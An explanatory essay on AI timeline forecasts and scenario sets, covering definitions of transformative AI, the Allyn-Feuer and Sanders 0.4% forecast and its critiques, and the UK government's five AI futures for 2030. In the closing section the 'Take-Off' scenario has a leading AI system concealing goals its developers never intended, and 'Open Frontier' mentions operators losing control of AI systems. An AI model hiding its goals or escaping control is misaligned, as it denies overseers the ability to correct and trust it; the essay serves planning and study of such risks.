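# Scenario sets and timeline forecasts for partial progress toward transformative AI

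## What do a date forecast and a set of scenarios each say about transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who plan for it use timeline forecasts and scenario sets. A timeline forecast gives the probability that transformative AI will arrive by a certain date, such as a 30% chance by 2035. A scenario set describes several possible futures, including some in which AI advances a long way but doesn't transform the economy because it remains too expensive, unreliable, scarce or restricted.

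Date forecasts get most of the attention, and they have changed quickly. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They advise planners to use such dates to structure scenarios, and not to optimise around any one of them. Whether that is good advice depends on what forecasts and scenarios each contain, and first of all on which event the forecasters are predicting.

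### Three definitions of the target

AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most paid work in many different fields at least as well as people do, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. Some researchers require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others score it against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, a scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57%. All of these definitions concern ability, so a single system could meet them before anyone outside the company that built it had used it.

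"Transformative AI" is a term about effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and then in more detail. Under the detailed version any one of these is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size
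- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition

Transformative AI does not have to be AGI. A system that greatly sped up science but could do little else would qualify. Karnofsky conceded that neither the rough nor the detailed version of the definition strictly implies the other. The rough version requires an actual transition, while AI that could do most jobs for the same cost as humans would meet the detailed version even if no transition had happened.

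*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, sets a stricter target. It defines "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and that people have already deployed at scale. It sets human cost at $25 an hour, including computation, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. That limit is lenient because it is above the 90th percentile of what people earn, but an AI as intelligent as a person would still fail the test if it needed outsized computing resources to run.

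GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, meets one definition of AGI but fails another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. As AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test. OpenAI's reported scores for the model range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google would count Astra as AGI regardless of these scores. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that generality came with language, a definition that also makes the chatbots of 2023 AGI. Astra clearly fails to meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target of nearly all valuable work, which includes nursing, plumbing and harvesting, because nobody has deployed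 cheap robots that do those jobs at scale.

The choice of definition can change a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A forecaster also has to choose which stage of AI progress to predict. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* distinguishes the date on which someone develops transformative AI from the date on which it transforms society. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, organisations build it into widely used products, and then productivity, employment or security measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. It is unclear how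 long the gaps between stages will last. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The ChatGPT figure measures only deployment, though, and not how far organisations have reorganised their work around the technology.

### A date forecast is a curve

Write T for the date on which the chosen milestone arrives. A timeline forecast is then a cumulative distribution,

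F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. The curve starts near zero and can only rise. It need not reach 100%: if a forecaster's curve levels off at 90%, the missing 10% is the chance that the milestone never arrives.

People usually quote one of three numbers from the curve, each of which is a point forecast when given alone. The first is the probability of arrival by a fixed year, which is the curve's height at that year. For example, Karnofsky claimed in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or P(T ≤ 2036) ≥ 0.10. The second is the median, the date at which the curve crosses 50%. The third is the mode, the single most likely year, when the curve climbs most steeply.

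A forecast's most likely year can differ from its median, and neither shows how wide the range of plausible dates is. In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord examined a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then because much of the probability lay in a long tail of later years. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord warned that a listener who hears "four years" will probably take it to mean three to five, and so miss nearly everything Kokotajlo meant to convey. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI was broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

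Some news reports have already been wrong because they confused the mode with the median. *AI 2027* is a detailed story about the near future that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that the story stayed centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, although his median had slipped to 2028. Early in 2026, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed its prediction back. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared the old mode with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but counting from 2027 made the delay look a year longer than it was.

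Forecasts have since shifted toward earlier dates. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Even the low end is above the 28% that Kokotajlo's curve of early 2026 gave for the longer period up to January 2029.

### Scenarios, sets and partitions

A full distribution over T already shows how uncertain the date is, so adding scenarios only to show that uncertainty would be redundant. The distribution does not describe what the world is like before T, or what it is like if T never comes.

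Ord's essay contains both a date forecast and scenarios. Ord divided Kokotajlo's probability curve into US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. These figures cover only the date of arrival, but Ord also described how an arrival in 2035 would differ from one in 2028. By 2035, other companies might lead the field, China might have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls, and unemployment from earlier AI systems might be in double digits.

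That description of 2035 is the beginning of a scenario, an internally consistent account of one possible future. A scenario may or may not have a probability attached. A scenario set is several contrasting scenarios meant to be considered together. A partition is stricter than a scenario set because its cases cannot overlap and must cover every possible outcome, so exactly one of them must come true. Ord's presidential terms are a partition of dates, provided that "later" includes "never".

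Many published sets are not partitions, because their scenarios overlap or leave out some possible futures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 list of impressive achievements that would not count as transformative AGI includes driverless trucks and human-level AI that is too expensive, and one world could easily contain both. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment in AI will continue and that AI will keep improving steadily. They mention that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could instead lead to sustained stagnation, but they state that they do not develop this alternative in detail.

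Overlaps and gaps in a set of scenarios don't matter for some purposes. Defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without listing everything else that might happen, and Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat AI the same way, by choosing futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. Overlaps and gaps start to matter when someone assigns probabilities to the scenarios. If scenarios overlap, their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%. If the set has a gap, scaling the listed probabilities up to 100% gives the missing futures a probability of zero. Adding an "anything else" scenario closes the gap.

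One way to build a partition is to ask a series of yes-or-no questions in order, and this requires conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The first two steps of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast make a convenient example. They gave a 60% chance that people will invent the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043. Given those algorithms, they put the chance of also finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans do at 40%. The probability of both is the product:

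P(algorithms and fast learning) = P(algorithms) × P(fast learning | algorithms) = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

The vertical bar means "given", so the 40% is the chance of fast learning only in worlds that already have the algorithms, not the chance of fast learning in general. The same two answers also determine the probabilities of the other cases. There is a 36% chance of algorithms without fast learning (0.60 × 0.60), which is a specific kind of partial progress, and a 40% chance of no such algorithms. Together with the 24% chance of both, these add up to 100%.

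Date forecasts can also be conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for such a slowdown. Suppose a reader thinks arrival in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown, thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance, and is sure that a slowdown would push arrival past 2027. The reader's overall probability for 2027 is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%.

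### The same 30%, two different worlds

Two forecasters could both give a 30% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 and still disagree about nearly everything that would happen in the other 70% of cases.

| State of the world at the end of 2035 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI has arrived | 30% | 30% |
| Plateau: AI stalled before it could do most human work | 55% | 10% |
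| Capable but expensive: AI can do most human work, but at far more than human cost | 10% | 55% |
| Anything else | 5% | 5% |

If transformative AI has not arrived by 2035, A gives a probability of 55/70, about 79%, that a plateau is the explanation. B gives the same probability to expensive AI. People still do most work in A's most likely version of 2035 because machines cannot do it. In B's most likely version, machines can do the work, and a government, an army or a rich company can buy it at human level for the few tasks that justify the price. A ministry would have reason to prepare differently for these two outcomes.

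Asking for the full curves might not expose the disagreement. If B expects computing to get cheaper, B's curve could climb soon after 2035 while A's stays flat, which would hint at the disagreement. But A might think a new research idea will probably end the plateau sometime in the 2040s. If both curves then follow the same path to 60% by 2050, A and B have identical distributions over T but still disagree just as much about what 2035 will look like.

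New evidence would make their forecasts diverge, however. If the price of computation fell tenfold by 2030, B should raise the 30% considerably, since B thinks cost is the main obstacle. A would have much less reason to change the estimate. So although the two agree on P(T ≤ 2035), they disagree on P(T ≤ 2035 | computation becomes ten times cheaper). Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters for conditional estimates like this, such as how a timeline changes under different levels of investment or different diplomacy.

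In principle, a single forecast could combine a date forecast with a set of scenarios by giving a probability to each state of the world in each period. But even four states in each of five periods would require twenty probabilities, and a forecaster would have very little evidence for most of them.

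## Does multiplying steps make transformative AI look too unlikely?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on success at the earlier steps. The first five were for suitable algorithms (60%), faster-than-human learning (40%), computing costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and enough chips and electricity (46%). The other five were for avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), AI-caused delays (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and a depression (95%). The judges of the contest they entered started with estimates between about 10% and 45%.

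The low answer made many readers suspect the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who lists enough stages, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them together can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that theirs was fair.

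### What the multiplication gets right and wrong

For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B).

This is always true, even when the events are dependent. Some critics were therefore wrong to object that the ten steps can't be multiplied because they are correlated. The conditional probabilities should account for the correlation. If cheap chips make a boom in chip factories more likely, the probability of a boom given cheap chips should be higher than its overall probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made adjustments like this in both directions. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build factories and power plants much faster than they otherwise expected, but would also face more war, regulation and engineered pandemics.

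The product is the probability that every step happens, which equals the probability of transformative AGI only if every step is necessary. Someone who thinks robots are optional should set that step to 100%, as the two authors suggest, which raises the product from 0.4% to 0.7%.

Alternative routes can matter much more. If the main route has probability p, and some other route has probability q of working when the main one fails, the total is p + (1 − p)q. With p at 0.4%, a q of 2% makes the total about six times as large. One critic pointed out that the chain includes five kinds of events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up. The critic proposed three examples of the latter: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each had a 5% chance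 of bringing about transformative AI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later or not at all, the total would rise to about 14%.

That calculation is too generous because it assumes that no war or pandemic could derail the rescued worlds afterwards. Applying the same derailment odds to them lowers the total to about 6%. The 5% figures were also only illustrations, and a world that is decades behind schedule would be hard to rescue. Still, Sanders conceded a lot for a paper with "<1%" in its title. He replied that the paper had not given these scenarios any explicit probability, and that doing so was reasonable and produced much higher numbers.

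A forecaster can also fail to update on earlier successes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump would have had about a 2% chance of surviving all six, but he won the nomination. The 50% estimate may have been fair for the first stage, but once a candidate has survived five stages, there is good reason to expect success at the sixth.

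An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thought Trump's support was equally likely to be solid, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or flimsy, with a 10% chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%, as in Silver's estimate. But if Trump survives it, the forecaster should think solid support much more likely, so the chance of surviving the second stage is 82%, the third 89%, and each of the last three about 90%. Multiplying these gives a 27% chance of surviving all six stages, compared with 1.6% when every stage is put at 50%, as Silver did.

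People find this kind of updating hard because their general outlook tends to shape their answers at every step. Reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk of AI takeover gave probabilities for a six-step chain, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of steps were positive. The sample is small, but this suggests that a forecaster who is too pessimistic about one step will often be too pessimistic about the rest.

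Cautious estimates for each step also multiply into a confident forecast that the outcome won't happen. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that they struggled to go as high as 80% on algorithms or above 80% on avoiding war. Sanders considered this a strength, because their uncertainty about each step made the product small, and anyone who wanted a high total had to be very sure about nearly every step. That is correct if all ten steps are necessary, but otherwise cautious estimates for each step produce an overconfident forecast.

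Defenders of the method have a reasonable case too. Businesses use similar chains to predict how many website visitors will become customers, which tends to work better than guessing the final rate directly, though they have past data for every step and no such data exists for transformative AI. The evidence that multi-step forecasts are usually too low is also thin, consisting mostly of memorable failures such as Silver's.

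Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their chain by running it again for 2100. With more time, most of the probabilities rise to 85% or above, the fast-learning step drops out, and the product is 41%. So the framework can produce a high number, but this does not show that they conditioned the 2043 figures properly. A poorly conditioned chain would also give a high answer once most of its inputs were near 100%.

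### Can progress on one step make up for another?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, publicly debated the paper with Sanders in 2023. He began by asking what the 60% probability for algorithms referred to. Sanders answered that it was the chance that, by 2043, there would be algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computing power.

Christiano still thought the question was badly posed, because better algorithms and more computing power can mostly substitute for each other. A crude algorithm can succeed with enough computing power, and an efficient one can run on worse chips. Similarly, very capable AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than a human's. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether robots will be good enough without knowing how good the AI will be. Christiano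 wanted forecasters to estimate progress on each factor, combine the estimates, and only then ask whether the total is enough.

His analogy was a sum of five normal variables. Take five independent quantities X₁ to X₅, each following a bell curve centred on zero, and let S be their sum. S also follows a bell curve centred on zero, so

P(S > 0) = 1/2.

The probability that all five are above zero is much lower:

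P(X₁ > 0 and … and X₅ > 0) = (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

If success depends on the sum of five results, one very good result can make up for several poor ones. In that case, a forecaster who requires all five to be above average will underestimate the chance of success by a factor of 16.

Sanders replied that the paper avoided this error because it multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano correctly said that conditioning didn't help. In the example, the chance that X₂ is above zero given that X₁ is above zero is still one half. The 1/32 is a valid probability, but it isn't the probability of the event being forecast.

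Sanders had a stronger reply about computing costs, because the paper does combine factors there. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the computing power that AGI might need into ten equally likely bands, most covering a factor of ten, and gave probabilities to five levels of chip improvement. They got the 16% by adding up the probabilities of the combinations that would cost less than a human worker, so efficient software can make up for mediocre chips in this part of the model. They similarly averaged over a wide range of possible needs for factories and power plants. Christiano acknowledged that his first criticism of the computing step had been unfair on this point.

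However, the model combines factors only within those steps. Algorithms, fast learning and robots each remain a separate requirement. The 16% is also sensitive to the width of the bands. Several combinations fall almost exactly on the $25 limit, and counting them as successes would raise the figure to about 25%.

Sanders doubted that existing robots could do most jobs, even if a human-level mind controlled them. He pointed out that plenty of people would remotely operate a robot for $1 an hour, yet hardly any company hires them. This is good evidence that the robots of 2023 couldn't do most jobs. Christiano answered that he had meant AI well beyond human level, and that robots mattered less than automating research.

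They also disagreed about how fast AI could learn. Christiano argued that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI in parallel and pool what the copies learn, so a skill that takes a person ten years might take the AI one year. Sanders thought the need for real-world feedback would limit this. An AI can play millions of games of Go overnight because a computer can simulate the board and score the result, but it can't practise teaching children to swim that way. If AGI arrived in 2038, only about four years would be left to train it for nearly every job.

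Christiano's argument about research affects the whole chain, because AI that could do the work of AI researchers and chip engineers would speed up progress on algorithms, computing costs, robots and factories all at once. Sanders gave two reasons to expect less. First, he argued that a shortage of brains doesn't hold research back, since millions of clever people could already work on AI but nobody pays them to. Second, he argued that automating part of a job leaves the rest as a bottleneck. If AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, which he thought would be helpful but not path-breaking. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal they burned, and computers helped to design better computers, but neither loop led to a sudden explosion of growth.

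Another participant answered that an AI that cost as much as a human hire would be worth much more, because it could work around the clock and developers could copy it instantly. Sanders suggested that the speed of AI self-improvement was the main point of disagreement, and Christiano agreed. The ten steps look like separate obstacles if self-improvement is slow, but if it is fast, most of them depend on how soon AI can do research.

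### Is there time left for a derailment?

The last five steps put the chance of avoiding derailment at 38%, which leaves a 62% chance that regulation, AI-caused delay, war, disease or a depression prevents transformative AGI by 2043. One critic thought 62% far too high because of when the first five steps would succeed. Their joint probability is about 1%, so if they succeed by 2043, they will probably succeed only just in time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected any success to come in the last five years. That leaves very little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. If the 62% were spread evenly over 20 years, the risk over the final two years would be only about 9%.

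Sanders replied that the first five steps give the probability that the world would develop transformative AGI if nothing derailed it, and the last five give the probability that nothing does. The derailments therefore don't come after the first five steps, and a pandemic in 2030 counts if it delays transformative AGI that would otherwise have arrived by 2042.

This answer fixes the arithmetic, since the world is then at risk for the whole 20 years. But it doesn't fit all the reasoning behind the numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the probability of a severe war partly because rival countries might attack when they saw AGI coming, and that motive would be strongest near the end. They also attributed most of the war risk to Taiwan, which made nearly all advanced AI chips in 2023. A world that had greatly expanded chip production might well depend less on Taiwan. Sanders called this a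 great criticism and said their figure might be too high because they had anchored on where factories were at the time.

The forecast stays very low even if a reader accepts the whole timing objection. Removing every derailment while leaving the first five steps unchanged raises the total from 0.4% to 1.1%.

### Which numbers matter most

The table shows how the product changes when some of the steps rise to 100% and the others keep their 2023 values.

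| Steps set to 100% | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| All five derailments avoided | 1.1% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and all five derailments | 4.4% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and computing cost | 10.4% |
| Those three and robots | 17% |
| Those three, robots, and chips and power | 38% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the difficulty of getting above 10% as a sign that their conclusion was robust. But the table also suggests that the forecast depends heavily on three judgements about software and computing costs, which together lower it by a factor of 26. They described their estimates for algorithms and for AGI's computing needs as very uncertain. Setting those three steps at 80%, 80% and 60% would make the forecast ten times as high, or 4%.

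### The 2023 inputs in December 2026

Driving was one of the paper's main examples of slow progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed decades of failed predictions about driverless cars and said it wasn't obvious that AI drivers would match humans on cost and quality even by 2043. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million miles, its taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still have trouble with unusual situations, and California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure.

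Sanders said in 2023 that wide deployment of robotaxis across the United States by 2030, with few elsewhere, would match his expectations. Superhuman driving on many measures would make him more optimistic about AGI, and cars that could quickly learn the roads of any country would make him much more optimistic. Waymo has achieved superhuman safety, but its cars cannot yet quickly learn the roads of any country.

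Christiano argued at the time that driving also bears on the paper's estimate of computing needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, and doubted that AI could match it with a thousandth of that. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, a car should need at least 10¹⁶ operations a second even with that thousandfold saving. Christiano thought the cars of 2023 used about 10¹⁴. Sanders called the argument excellent but resisted it, because those cars still drove worse than people and coped badly with unfamiliar places. Waymo's safety record has weakened the first of those two objections.

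Language models give more reason to doubt the same estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that training a human-level AI would take between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations in total. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶. That is at least 10,000 times less than the low end of the range, and some of these models advanced the frontier. They aren't transformative AGI, so they don't directly refute the estimate, but they do a great deal of skilled mental work that the estimate would have led people to expect only from much larger training runs.

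Some of that work already costs less than the $25-an-hour limit. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months. The AI bill was about $120,000, and the engineer who led the project thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At $25 an hour, $120,000 buys 4,800 hours, or less than two and a half years of one person's labour. The AI was cheaper than a team of three working for a year at that rate, although people still had to direct and check it. The 16% was for AI that could do nearly any job at this price. One software project isn't enough to produce a new figure, but the 16% is hard to defend as a current estimate.

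AI's share of AI research is the best available evidence on the disagreement about self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That is much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for, since they had expected companies to take years to work out how to use AI well. But it doesn't yet prove Christiano right. By the arithmetic Sanders used for OpenAI, handing 26% of the work to AI would let people do only about 1.35 times as much. Kaplan also wrote that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits Sanders's view that cheap labour would leave capital as the constraint.

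Spending on chips has far exceeded the paper's projections. In 2023 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned about $4 billion a quarter from data centres, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described its growth of 50% a year as blistering. That rate would have produced about $17 billion a quarter by late 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reported total quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it (roughly $108 billion) from data centres.

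Revenue is an imperfect measure of production because prices and profit margins also change, and it doesn't show whether anyone can build enough power plants. But lower computing needs would make construction easier too. The paper estimates the chance of building enough chips and power at 3% if AGI needs 100 million silicon wafers and 86% if it needs one million. Evidence that AI needs less computing therefore raises the probability of both the cost step and the construction step, as Christiano's argument about trade-offs implies.

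Events have given little reason to abandon the 60% estimate for robots, less than for any other step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that doing a tenth of the world's work with AI would take about 40 million new robots a year, at no more than about $200,000 each. Nobody makes general-purpose robots in numbers close to that.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used Anthropic's early 2023 valuation of $4.1 billion as evidence. They supposed that transformative AGI would be worth $100 trillion a year and that Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years. The company would then have been worth $10 trillion, so they concluded that informed investors did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest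 IPO ever* (November 2026). On the paper's assumptions, the implied chance of capturing that tenth has risen from about 0.004% to 1.75%.

The valuation argument was never strong, because a company can be worth $1.75 trillion if investors expect large profits from AI that falls well short of doing nearly all human work. But anyone who accepted the argument in 2023 should accept that it now supports the opposite conclusion.

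These events have made several of the forecast's inputs out of date, but the forecast itself doesn't resolve until the start of 2043. A world in which AI does most office work while people still do most of the nursing and plumbing would count in favour of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The arrival of transformative AGI before 2043 would be much stronger evidence against their forecast than its absence would be for it. A forecaster who said 20% gave arrival 50 times as much probability as their 0.4%, while their 99.6% for non-arrival is only about 1.25 times that forecaster's 80%.

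## How do planners build sets of AI futures, and what do the sets show about the routes?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast assigns a single probability, 99.6%, to all futures without transformative AGI. Scenario planners try to describe the different futures within that 99.6%. AI might have stalled, it might work well but cost too much, or the law might keep it out of most workplaces. Each of these outcomes has different causes.

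Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and what could follow. He had no past nuclear wars to extrapolate from, so he described sequences of events in enough detail for officials to argue about them. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. One of his team's scenarios had oil-producing countries restricting supply, so Shell's managers had already discussed that situation when the 1973 oil crisis began. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) classes scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from statistical forecasting and expert judgement.

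### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest procedure produces four futures:

1. Choose a decision and an end date.
2. List the factors that could change how the decision turns out.
3. Keep the factors that are both important and hard to predict. Planners call these critical uncertainties.
4. Pick two that can vary independently, and give each of them two contrasting values.
5. Cross them and write a story for each of the four combinations.

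Suppose a ministry planning for 2035 asks whether AI will stall or be able to do most office work, and whether it will cost more or less than staff. Combining the answers gives four futures. AI could transform the economy in the one where it can do the work and costs less than staff. The other three are kinds of partial progress. If the ministry had only asked whether AI will succeed, it would probably not have thought of the future where AI is able but expensive.

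The axes can have more than two values. Convergence Analysis crosses three dates for AGI (in about five years, in about 20, or no time soon) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine futures. A planner who studied the two axes separately would miss that the better date may depend on how hard safety is. A later date may look better on its own because it leaves more time to prepare, but if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier date might be better because the benefits would come sooner.

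### Striking out combinations

The grid soon becomes unmanageable as factors are added. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at around four to six factors. It cites a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose factors produced 486 combinations. They assessed the factors one at a time instead, which left out the interactions between them. Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations.

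In morphological analysis, a planner lists the possible values of each factor, counts the combinations, removes the contradictory ones, and groups the rest into a few stories. The planner can judge pairs of values instead of whole futures, because one impossible pair rules out every future that contains it.

Here is an invented example with three factors for 2035:

- **Ability:** AI handles narrow tasks only, does most office work, or beats experts at nearly all mental work.
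- **Price:** AI costs more than human staff, or less.
- **Use:** a few firms use AI, most firms use it with people checking the results, or most firms let it work unsupervised.

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations.

| Combination struck out | Futures removed | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 18 |
| Narrow AI working unsupervised in most firms | 2 | 16 |
| AI that costs more than staff working unsupervised in most firms | 2 (a third had already gone) | 14 |
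| AI that beats experts and costs less than staff, but that only a few firms use | 1 | 13 |

The first exclusion is almost a logical necessity, but the last is a guess about behaviour that could be wrong, since a government might ban the system or its developer might keep it for itself. So a planner who seems to be removing only impossible futures can also remove a possible one.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Advanced AI* to build a real set of scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important for policy and reasonably independent of each other. They dropped public backlash because they saw it mainly as a cause of other factors on the list, and job losses because they saw them mainly as an effect. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI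 can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

They then excluded some pairs and triplets. For example, they ruled out an all-out US–China AI race without automated AI research, because they doubted that governments would treat AI as a top security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. The four exclusions they list would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. They used their judgement to narrow these to about ten stories, which they revised after comments from 20 outside experts.

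### The UK government's five futures for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office first developed in 2023. In the first version, more than 70 experts helped to choose five critical uncertainties. Taking two extremes of each gave 32 combinations, which the office cut to 13 before the experts voted for the final five. The 2026 version has six critical uncertainties:

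- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and whether shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms slow it down
- **Distribution and access:** how many companies and countries can build the best AI, and who can afford to use it
- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how much criminals and hostile states gain from it
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much they let it do by itself
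- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on rules or compete for advantage

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The ends of the scale are plausible extremes for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
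|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores aren't precise. An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution.

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. On the slow one, AI beats people at a minority of mental tasks. It writes nearly all code and handles well-defined jobs like a competent assistant, but skilled people still do better at original ideas, open-ended projects and sensitive judgements. On the middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most mental tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. On the fast one, it outperforms experts at almost every mental task.

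Slow Burn and Open Frontier both follow the slow trajectory. In Slow Burn, organisations don't trust AI with much, and legal and social limits hold it back further. In Open Frontier, firms turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which are cheap enough to spread widely. Criminals also get them, and operators occasionally lose control of an AI system altogether.

AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the results are very different. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, other firms let AI run whole projects, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Take-Off is the only scenario on the fast trajectory. AI takes over AI research, improves rapidly, and outperforms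 experts from 2029, while the leading system conceals goals that its developers never intended.

None of the scenarios includes a policy response by the UK government. The office left this out so that departments could add their own policies and see what changes. Other governments do act. In Take-Off, for example, the United States takes control of access to the best systems. The scenarios therefore describe what Britain might face if its government did nothing, which makes them gloomier than a forecast should be.

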